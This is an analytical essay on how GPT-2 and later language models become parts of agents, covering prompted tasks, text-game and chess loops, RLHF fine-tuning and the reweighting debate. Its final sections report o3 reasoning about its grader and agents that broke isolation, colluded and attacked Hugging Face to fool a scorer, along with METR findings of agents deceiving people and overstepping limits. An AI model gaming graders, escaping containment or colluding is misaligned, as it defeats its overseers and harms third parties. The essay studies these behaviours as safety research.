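A prompt can set a task as well as suggest an author. Radford and colleagues made this the main subject of their paper on GPT-2. They pointed out that a system built for one job, such as translating French, learns $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, whereas a general system must learn $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. GPT-2 has no separate input for the task, but people often name a task in words before they do it, so a user can state the task in the prompt. If a few words can make GPT-2 summarise an article, a few others might make it choose a move in a game, and a short program could then carry out the move.

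### Tasks set by text alone

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize, translate and answer questions without changing its weights. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, let GPT-2 write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. "TL;DR" means "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a short version of a long post. For translation into French, the prompt listed pairs of sentences, each with the English, an equals sign and the French, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. For factual questions, the prompt listed some example questions with short answers.

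| Task | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (ROUGE average) | 21.4 | 32.8 for the best trained system |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly higher for replacing each word from a word list |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired translations |
| Factual questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that look up documents |
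| Questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | 89 for people, with the best trained system close behind |

ROUGE and BLEU measure how much a text overlaps with one that a person wrote. The summaries are the clearest evidence that the prompt set the task, because the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 when Radford and colleagues removed the hint. But the summaries don't show much skill, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2 often focused on the end of the article and confused details such as how many cars had crashed.

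The translation result surprised the researchers, who had removed pages in other languages from the training data. A language detector found only 10 MB of French in the 40 GB that remained, so GPT-2 must have learned mostly from short bits of French quoted in English pages. One page, for example, quotes someone who hates the word "perfume" but finds "parfum" somewhat better.

GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly, though it was right 63% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Its wrong answers were often closely related to the question. When asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, for example, it named Janet Yellen, who had held the job. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, got only 14 out of 100 right under the same conditions, so GPT-2's score is less poor than it looks.

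Radford and colleagues considered these abilities far from usable in practice. But a change in the prompt's wording had switched the model between summarising, translating and answering questions without any change to its weights, and a system that acts needs this ability to switch tasks.

### From continuation to action

Suppose that a program describes a situation in text and asks GPT-2 to continue. The program reads the continuation as a command, carries it out and adds a description of the result to the text. Then GPT-2 continues again. If $h_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ the command and $o_{t+1}$ the description of what happened, the loop is

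$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_{t+1}$$

where $\sim$ means "drawn from" and $\oplus$ means "followed by". This is nearly the cycle of actions and observations with which *Embedded Agency* begins, but it has no reward.

*Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Zork I, an adventure game in which the player types commands. The game's text describes a living room with a doorway to the east, a nailed-up door to the west, a trophy case and a large rug. The player has a brass lantern. GPT-2 produced "move rug" as one continuation. When a program sends those words to the game, the game prints that moving the rug has revealed a closed trap door, and the program adds this to the text. "Open trap door" is now a likely continuation, because people who find a trap door in a story usually open it.

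GPT-2 predicts the command and the game's response in the same way. If the program didn't stop it after the command, it would invent the response too. The reverse happened in AI Dungeon, a 2019 game in which GPT-2 wrote the story and a person typed the hero's actions. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), a player complained that it sometimes tried to control the player's character. Decision theory assumes a boundary between an agent and its environment, but in a loop like this the program has to set it.

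### Chess by prediction

The chess game in that post began in December 2019, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2 could play chess. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a version running within a week. Chess is easy to turn into text because players already record their games as strings of moves. Presser trained GPT-2 further on these records, still only to predict what came next. During a game, his program gave GPT-2 the moves so far, discarded any illegal continuation and played the move that GPT-2 predicted.

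Alexander, who plays chess about once every couple of years, won in 26 moves. GPT-2 kept up with him until its thirteenth move, when it put its queen where Alexander's queen could take it. A commenter who analysed the game found that Alexander's opening happened to resemble a standard one, the Indian Game, in which that queen move often puts White's king in check. In this game, Alexander had moved his own queen in the way. GPT-2 had only the list of moves, so it had to work out the position from scratch each turn, and Branwen thought describing the board in the text would make it play much better.

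GPT-2 chose every move, but the effort to win came from the people whose chess games it had learned to predict. Gurkenglas, who had started the *Implications of GPT-2* thread, commented that it was "just guessing how the game will continue", and that after a blunder it might guess that both players were fools and play accordingly. Someone asked how anyone could distinguish this from trying to win, since the players in the training games had presumably been doing that. Another reader answered that a system trying to win will get better at it, while GPT-2 would always play like its data. Improvement isn't quite the right test, because a chess program can rank moves by their chances of winning without learning from one game to the next.

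Changing the prompt is a better test. In the version Presser put online, each training game began with its result and the players' ratings. To make strong moves more likely, he prompted GPT-2 with a header in which Black had won and both players were highly rated. A player who wants to win would try to play well without such a header. If the header described a defeat in a game between two beginners, a good predictor should play badly. Karvonen later found a similar effect in a chess model, which played worse after a random opening. The closest thing to a goal in Presser's system was therefore the result in the header, which he could change by editing the prompt.

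Better prediction alone greatly reduced the blunders. Nicholas Carlini reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess at roughly the level of skilled humans. OpenAI had designed the model to write English and had also trained it to follow instructions, but nobody had designed it for chess.

### A separate part that wants points

Yao and colleagues added a component that does pursue a result. Their system, called CALM, used the smallest GPT-2, which they trained further on 426 transcripts of people playing text games, none from the 28 games they later tested it on. On each turn, GPT-2 reads the previous description and command and the current description, then proposes 30 commands. Software removes any that it predicts will have no effect. A much smaller network, the learner, then estimates a value for each remaining command and picks one at random, with higher-valued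 commands more likely.

The value $Q(o, a)$ is an estimate of the points that will follow if the player gives command $a$ in situation $o$. After each turn, training moves it towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

where $r$ is the points just scored, $o'$ is the new situation, $a'$ runs over the commands available there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose that climbing down through the trap door earns 25 points, that the steps before it earn none, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once the learner has seen this happen often enough, climbing down has a value of 25, opening the trap door 22.5 and moving the rug 20.25. The learner will then favour moving the rug because of what lies two steps ahead. GPT-2 proposes the same command because people playing such games tend to try it.

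GPT-2 made the learning practical. The game in the example recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, and nearly all of them are useless, like "eat troll with egg". A cruder version of CALM, which only counted pairs of words, suggested "lock room" and "knock on door" in the living room. The version with GPT-2 raised the average score by 69% over the best previous system of its kind. In 8 games it even beat systems that received a list of valid commands from the game. In one of these, Inhumane, it scored 25.7, compared with 3 for a leading system that relied on such a list.

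The goal came from the games' points and the learner's estimates of them. Yao and colleagues kept the points out of GPT-2's training so that it would remain useful across games. If someone reversed the scoring and retrained only the learner, the same GPT-2 would help a system trained to lose. It would be less helpful, though, because it had learned from people who mostly wanted to make progress, so it would rarely propose the most self-destructive commands.

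### Putting the instruction in the text

Li and colleagues gave the language model a larger role in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022). They used VirtualHome, a simulated household, and BabyAI, a simple world of rooms and objects in which a character follows written instructions. Their program converted the instruction, the actions so far and the current surroundings into text for GPT-2. They used GPT-2's internal representations of this text to select an action, rather than having it write a command, and trained the combined network on the tasks.

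The system started with GPT-2's weights and did well on tasks it had not met in training. Some of the benefit of those weights seems to come from a general ability to process sequences, rather than from what GPT-2 had read about kitchens. Li and colleagues found that the system also worked when its surroundings were written as sequences other than English text.

The instruction specified the goal, so a person could change the goal between runs, but the tendency to follow instructions was part of the trained network. This differs significantly from CALM, where removing the learner would leave a GPT-2 that had never been rewarded for reaching a goal.

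### The model, the loop or the whole

Grace's standard, finding a new route to a blocked outcome, helps distinguish the learner from GPT-2. If the game's designers nailed the trap door shut, CALM's learner would gradually lower the value it assigns to moving the rug and favour some other way of scoring. GPT-2 would keep proposing to move the rug, because its weights and the room's description would stay the same. The learner meets the standard, but it can only choose from the actions GPT-2 proposes, so getting through the game takes both.

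A loop without a learner can also meet the standard for a while. Suppose the text starts by saying that the adventurer is determined to find the treasure. If it later says that a door won't open, a good predictor will write that the adventurer tries another way, since determined people do. This works only while the sentence about the treasure is still in the model's input. If each turn adds 60 tokens, GPT-2's 1,024 tokens cover about 17 turns, but the ideal solutions to the games in Yao and colleagues' tests take 98 moves on average. The program can maintain the aim by copying the sentence to the top of the text on every turn, even though the model has no lasting aim.

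A program can also supply a goal and use a language model to work out how to achieve it. It could ask the model what actions are available, what would happen after each, and how many paperclips there would be at the end. Then it could choose the action that leads to the most paperclips. This is how a consequentialist chooses, with the model supplying the probabilities and a line of code supplying the utility function. GPT-2 would have been hopeless at this, because it couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, but the design needs only more accurate answers from the same kind of model.

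It therefore makes sense to look for an agent in the whole system, including the prompt and the code around the model, because a safety assessment of the model alone can miss one. A goal in the prompt or code is somewhat reassuring because people can read it and stop the program that keeps it going, which they can't do with a tendency that training has put into the weights.

### Drexler's services

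A month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 200-page report on how AI might become extremely capable without being an agent. Scott Alexander reviewed it on Slate Star Codex in August 2019. His main example was a superintelligent Google Translate, which would handle multilingual puns better than any human but would not want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

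Drexler expected a large collection of such services, each superhuman at its own job. One might design rockets and another run presidential campaigns, but the campaign service could not design a rocket. Alexander compared this to how people built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines, whereas evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body. Drexler accepted that someone would eventually build a dangerous agent, but he hoped that by then AI services would help people detect and contain it. In the meantime, he was more concerned about ordinary bugs and misuse.

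Gurkenglas wrote in *Implications of GPT-2* that the model "sure doesn't look like AI services, lumpy or no". ("Lumpy" probably refers to Robin Hanson's question of whether a few large systems or many small ones would provide such services.) Gurkenglas was right about specialisation, because Drexler pictured a separate system for each job, while GPT-2 did several jobs, though badly, with one set of weights. But GPT-2 did fit the other part of Drexler's picture, in which a system can have broad abilities without having aims.

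In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report in light of GPT-4. He thought its general model of AI development still fitted quite well, although he had expected specialised systems and had not anticipated one technology that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that general models are easy to adapt to narrow roles, so they can support a world of services. But he also wrote that language models may make general agents more directly accessible than people had thought, and could readily act out the worst kinds of agent.

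That last concession weakens his case more than the one about specialisation. The services account was reassuring largely because it treated a general agent as a separate and harder project. But once a general predictor exists, a short program that runs it in a loop can turn it into an agent.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Alexander doubted in his review that people would stop at services. He imagined a system built with 2019 methods that would study records of how people had obtained paperclips and give plans to a human, who would then make paperclips 10% more effectively. He expected pressure to build an agent that carried out its own plans, because it would do better. Drexler disagreed, and Alexander did not understand why. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler still argued that services can perform similar functions while giving people more opportunities for control, but he now thought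 that people would probably build general agents anyway.

Many critics of the review cited Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents have an advantage in learning as well as in acting. To illustrate the advantage in acting, suppose a job takes 200 steps, a model needs five seconds for each, and a person needs a minute to approve it. The job takes about 3.6 hours with the person and 17 minutes without. A company might remove the person just to finish the job sooner, without any interest in creating an agent.

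The advantage in learning comes from choosing what to find out. Alexander noted that people constantly decide what to pay attention to, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and he wondered whether AI could keep advancing without doing this. In CALM, a small example of the benefit, the learner could try moving the rug and see what was underneath, whereas GPT-2's transcripts showed only what their players had happened to try.

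Some of Alexander's readers made a stronger claim, that a tool becomes an agent as soon as it represents itself. One reader replied that the word "agent" implies a utility function over the real world, which self-reference alone does not produce. A doctoral student working on the subject added that being able to influence the world does not automatically make a system want to, and that developers can build systems that are indifferent to long-term effects. These are good objections to the claim about self-reference, but they don't affect the argument from usefulness, which is about what people will choose to build. That argument gives a reason to expect agents that finish jobs, and much less reason to expect agents with unlimited ambitions.

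By late 2026 people had built such agents on a large scale. The agents that METR tests are loops of the same basic kind, and the best complete about half of the software tasks that would take an expert more than a working day. Most of the progress since GPT-2 has been in reliability. A player who can't recover from mistakes and gets each move right 90% of the time will complete a 98-move game about once in 30,000 attempts. At 99%, the player will complete it in 37% of attempts. Current agents can also read an error message and try again, and their underlying models, unlike GPT-2, are trained with rewards.

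This settles part of an argument from the comments on *Two small experiments on GPT-2*. A commenter argued that an AI would have to generate actions within its environment to take over the world, and that "language models simply don't work that way". That is still true of the network by itself, which only produces probabilities, but people could build programs that use those probabilities to act. The same commenter expected that people would eventually want an AI that interacts sensibly with the world on its own, but thought they would probably have to solve the problems in *Embedded Agency* first, including how an agent should reason about itself as part of the world. Developers began building such systems without solving those problems.

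The commenter had also argued that no choice of next word would lead a model to seize more resources. But when a model runs in a loop with access to a cloud-computing account, a few of the possible next words would cause the loop to rent another server. Whether the model writes those words depends on its prompt and training, and producing only text no longer prevents it from gaining resources.

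## Fine-tuning GPT-2 with rewards

CALM didn't use the game's points to train GPT-2. But a year earlier, in September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had used a score to train GPT-2's weights in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to teach a model tasks that people can judge but can't easily define, such as writing a good summary. Developers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback and have used versions of it to turn many language models into assistants.

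### Turning choices into a score

Prediction trains a model on terrible poems and great ones alike, so someone who wants only great ones has to supply that preference separately, as *GPT-2 preference learning* did for poetry with Ziegler and colleagues' method. The basic version has four steps:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of the same text.
2. A person picks the best one.
3. A reward model, which starts as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, learns to give the chosen continuation a higher number than the other three.
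4. Reinforcement learning adjusts another copy of GPT-2 to write continuations that get high numbers.

If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's number for continuation $y$ of text $x$, and the person chose continuation $b$, training the reward model minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. For example, if the four continuations score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the reward model predicts that a person will pick the highest-scoring one 61% of the time.

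The reward model is necessary because people cannot score continuations fast enough for training. In the simplest tasks, people made 5,000 choices, while the training in step 4 needed scores for two million continuations. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked people to rate continuations from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training, and even good labellers used the scale differently.

Choosing the best of four texts is also hard to do consistently. Two of the researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The labellers OpenAI hired through Scale AI agreed with one another 38% of the time on which continuation was happiest and 46% of the time on which summary of a Reddit post was best. GPT-2 was therefore trained on a score that predicted fairly inconsistent opinions.

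### What the penalty prevents

Ziegler and colleagues did not train GPT-2 on the reward model's number alone. They used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the copy in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain continuation, that continuation loses $4.6\beta$ points. The average of the logarithm over everything the copy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so training as a whole maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model.

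One reason for the penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Ziegler and colleagues tested GPT-2 without the penalty, using an automatic score for positive sentiment in place of human judgments. Given a line from a novel about a woman who would always love a man, GPT-2 wrote a continuation that included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty sharply lowers the reward for such strings, because the original GPT-2 would almost never write them. It also keeps the outputs varied. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

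For positive sentiment, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at about 10 nats. This makes a typical continuation about 22,000 times as likely under the new model as under the old one. Continuations were 24 tokens long, so the average increase per token was only a factor of about 1.5, which was enough to change what the passage said.

### Cheerful constables and copied summaries

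All the main experiments used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. In the two style tasks, the model continued a few lines from a novel. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. In one scene, three characters approach a constable's desk in a police station. In the original GPT-2's continuations, they introduce themselves or ask for an officer. In the fine-tuned model's, the constable tends to smile, in one case "obviously pleased to see them".

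Fine-tuning GPT-2 to summarize took 60,000 comparisons by labellers, who had to keep judging new outputs as the model changed. The table shows the share of 1,024 texts for which at least two of three labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's summary.

| Compared with | News articles | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 91% | 96% |
| A summary that a person had written | 84% | 96% |
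| The first three sentences of the text | 40% | 45% |

The fine-tuned model's summaries easily beat those by human writers but lost to the first three sentences of the text, so the model had probably not learned to summarise well. Ziegler and colleagues found that it mostly copied whole sentences from the text, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. They had told labellers to reject inaccurate summaries but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When they checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones were accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 of each for the original GPT-2. The training had made the summaries much more accurate by teaching the model to copy, which nobody had intended.

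Labellers preferred copied sentences even to accurate summaries written by people, so accuracy doesn't explain their preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers wanted to work quickly, and that checking whether a summary copied the text was a fast way to choose. The researchers thought the human summaries were better. The model had learned to produce what the labellers chose, but those choices had come to differ from what the researchers wanted. The preference rates can't reveal this difference, because the same workforce supplied the training choices and judged the results.

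### The reversed sign

During one training run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI explained that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to leave the pull towards natural language intact. In effect, training maximised

$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

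The instructions told labellers never to choose sexually explicit text, however cheerful it was, so the reward model gave such text very low scores. When the sign of the reward was accidentally reversed, this text received the highest scores, and GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that labellers who saw something wrong could halt the training.

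The incident shows that the optimisation depends little on what the score means, since a reward model that can recognise the best text can also recognise the worst, and the same procedure can optimise for either. It also shows that the penalty protects against only some failures, because it kept the text fluent and so made the result worse than gibberish. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post, cites the incident and asks whether a similar slip in a far more capable system could lead to something worse than extinction. OpenAI's accident did show that a coding error can produce a badly optimised system, but the rest of the scenario needs a system that can act on the world, and this model could only write text, 24 tokens at a time.

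The training procedure pushed GPT-2's weights towards obscene text, and afterwards the model wrote obscene text. If someone had corrected the sign and resumed training, the same procedure would have pushed the weights the other way. Nothing in the incident suggests that GPT-2 had acquired a goal of offending people, preferred either outcome, or would have done anything to protect one. However, GPT-2 had no way to protect an outcome, so the incident is not evidence about what a more capable model would do.

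### The likeliest ending and the best one

In reward training, the model writes a whole passage and the reward model scores it, whereas prediction training compares the model's predictions with an author's text. The score affects every token in the passage, including tokens that only led up to the part the labellers liked.

In a simplified example, the original GPT-2 can follow the opening "The surgeon came into the waiting room" with only three pairs of sentences. The reward model gives 2 points for good news and 0 for bad news, whether or not the surgeon smiles.

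| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Probability after training, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looked tired. The operation had failed. | 56% | 0 | 15% |
| She looked tired. The operation had gone well. | 24% | 2 | 47% |
| She was smiling. The operation had gone well. | 20% | 2 | 39% |

The likeliest continuation has the lowest reward. The last column comes from a formula that Ziegler and colleagues give for the model that makes the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty:

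$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each continuation's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, the factor for good news is 7.4.

The chance that the surgeon is smiling rises from 20% to 39%, although the smile itself is not rewarded. This happens because, in the original model's text, good news always follows a smile but follows a tired look only 30% of the time. Prediction training would never make this change. If surgeons in the training text look tired 80% of the time and smile the other 20%, a model that writes "smiling" more than 20% of the time has a higher loss than one that matches the text, regardless of how the operations turn out.

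The difference also shows up in the gradient. Leaving the penalty aside, reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction of

$$\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which measures how a change in the parameters would alter the chance of each output, weighted by how good the output is. This has the same form as the sum that ordinary gradient descent left out in the example of the self-fulfilling forecast, which is why the predictor there had no incentive to steer. In reward training, steering the rest of the passage is part of what the developers are asking for.

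### Whether rewards make a predictor an agent

People who work on reinforcement learning would call the fine-tuned GPT-2 an agent without a second thought. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out the general approach before GPT-2 existed, uses the word for any system that trains on a reward model's scores. That is only a convention, but there is a better argument in the waiting-room example. For the optimal model, the probability of a first sentence $s$ is proportional to

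$$\rho(s)\; \mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right]$$

The second factor averages over everything that might follow $s$, giving more weight to good results. An agent in the decision-theoretic sense also weighs each option by its possible outcomes. Unlike such an agent, the fine-tuned model still takes the original probabilities into account, and it samples from the options instead of always choosing the top one. Reducing $\beta$ gives the rewards more influence relative to the original probabilities.

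Steven Byrnes had made a similar distinction about six weeks before OpenAI published its results. His *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* argued that reinforcement learning produces a world-model attached to an output channel and optimises the two together, whereas self-supervised learning produces more or less a bare world-model. He restricted his safety argument to systems trained entirely by self-supervised learning. He left open whether developers could "sprinkle in some supervised or reinforcement learning", perhaps as a fine-tuning step or as a way of getting answers out of the model, and how that would affect safety.

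Byrnes left the question open and later added a note that he was no longer excited about the whole direction. But the post lists what can go wrong when people train a question-answerer by reward, including that it might optimise a proxy for what they wanted. OpenAI's summariser soon became an example of this. Under Byrnes's distinction, even a small amount of reward training matters, because it makes the model's outputs part of what training optimises.

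The fine-tuned GPT-2 did not necessarily look ahead or seek the labellers' approval. The formula describes what the best model would write, but not how a network would arrive at it. A network could write "smiling" more often because it represents the good news to come, or because training has made cheerful words more likely everywhere. Suppose that OpenAI had replaced the summariser's labellers with people who hated copying, but had not trained the model any further. A system that wanted approval and knew about the change would stop copying. The summariser would have carried on, since nothing in its input mentioned labellers and it had only the habits it had learned in earlier training. If training had resumed, the whole system of labellers, reward model and updates would eventually have found another way to a high score, which is what Grace's standard requires.

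*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) makes the strongest case that such training only reweights what a predictor already does. Reward alone would make a language model write only the best-scoring text. Adding a KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian updating, in which the original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model approximates the posterior. On this reading, rewarding happy text is rather like having GPT-2 predict a story given that the story is cheerful. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

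*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers whether this is true of real systems. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis, as it calls the idea, is that a reward-trained model is still a predictor, only of a narrower range of text. It treats the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain, partly because the mathematics describes the optimum, which developers rarely reach. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their models and the optimum after two million continuations, although more training largely closed it.

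GPT-2 gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so it "already had" every behaviour that anyone could write down, including a proof of any provable theorem that fits in its output. In practice, though, training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model produces it often enough to be rewarded. Suppose that a task takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts, so rewarding only complete successes teaches it nothing. If practice on the separate steps raises each to 90%, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. This training only reweights existing behaviour, but the trained model can complete a task that nobody would ever have seen the original complete.

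The two views are more compatible than they look. The formula for the optimal model describes a reweighted predictor, but it also makes the model's choice of first sentence depend on how much reward the finished text is likely to receive. If the predictor can write the words of someone who plans, a reward for successful plans will make it write them most of the time. The reweighting view then explains where the planning came from without establishing what goal it serves.

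### Reweighting in later models

Researchers now test the reweighting view mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. They sample the original model many times on problems that only the reward-trained version solves at the first attempt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this with 29 school-level problems. The original model solved them 23.5% of the time with a single sample and solved all 29 at least once within 64 samples. Short reward training had therefore made the model reliable on problems it could already solve. But when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to about 41%, and they concluded that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

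The results for agents are similar so far. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) examined models that search for information before answering, and found that rewards mostly made them favor those of their existing search strategies that led to correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary reward training tends to stay within the original model's range because it has no success to reinforce when every sampled attempt at a problem fails. It argues that an ordered series of problems can get past this limit, much as in the ten-step example. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as debated whether reward training teaches new abilities.

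All of this concerns models' abilities. A model could acquire a new aim without gaining a new ability, by using an old one more often and in more situations. To look for such a change, researchers have to compare what a model tries to do before and after reward training.

### Thinking about the grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published such a comparison in September 2025. They looked at the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, at different points in the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In tests for bad behavior, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, gives these figures and looks at the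 wider pattern of "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored that goes beyond what the task describes.

During training, metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and behaviour. In at least one test, it increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. It also depended on the stakes. In one version of a test, the model learned that a high score on some questions would prevent its deployment, and in another, that a low score would. Reasoning about being in an evaluation grew during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose.

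The researchers compared stages of one model's training, so their results are good evidence that the rewards encouraged such reasoning. If hidden checks decide the score, a model that reasons about them will tend to score better. Training had fitted GPT-2's summariser to its labellers' shortcuts without the model representing the labellers at all, whereas o3 could write about its grader and adjust accordingly.

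The reasoning is weaker evidence about o3's ultimate aim. A model might think about the grader because it pursued high scores for their own sake, because it had a later aim that depended on passing, or merely because it had picked up a useful habit. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming may be hard to classify in this way. In one of their examples, the model reasons that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which is evidence against a long-term aim. The rate of bad behaviour fluctuated during training but did not rise overall, and the model rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks.

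In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3's rate of metagaming fell after later training from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% in the released version, and its rate of bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

### The agents that studied their scorer

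In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them, they say, joined the attack.

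The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check their method and fail them for cheating. Many of the agents also had tasks that, through an oversight, were impossible to complete honestly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then go further.

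This is goal-directed behaviour. When one route to a passing score seemed closed, the agents spent days looking for others, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Systems built on next-token prediction can therefore do more than execute fixed behaviours, like the robot that shoots at blue things. The investigation can't show how much of the behaviour came from reward training, because it left out earlier incidents during training and concentrated on about a week of activity. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they caution that those tools are often unreliable.

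It is harder to say whether the agents had long-term aims. Carlsmith's definition requires goals that extend beyond the period that training scores. Most of what the agents did fits the narrower aim of getting a passing score on the task at hand. But Cotra's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. They also joined projects that continued after their own runs had ended. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this.

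Training may have given the agents an aim that covers the whole group, or a general drive to defeat scorers regardless of whose score it is. The agents may also have been continuing a pattern from human writing, which is full of teams whose members make sacrifices. A model trained on that writing could take on the role of a teammate when placed among apparent colleagues. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested more simply that the system is trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating or hiding things happens to help. That explains most of the attack but not the sacrifices. Researchers could test these explanations by giving similar agents a chance to help others when nobody is scoring anything, or by comparing versions of a model from before and after reward training.

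None of these explanations requires an agent that behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity. Cotra writes that the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky or play the long game". Before the attack, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July attack was far larger than the earlier cases in the report, but the agents' apparent motive was similar.

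This did not reassure Cotra. She thought the agents could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had focused on them instead of on an automatic scorer, and she judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal judgement about a trend, and it concerns how far agents will go for a score as much as what they ultimately want. Agents whose aim lasts only as long as a test can still do a lot of damage if the test lasts for days and they can reach other people's computers.
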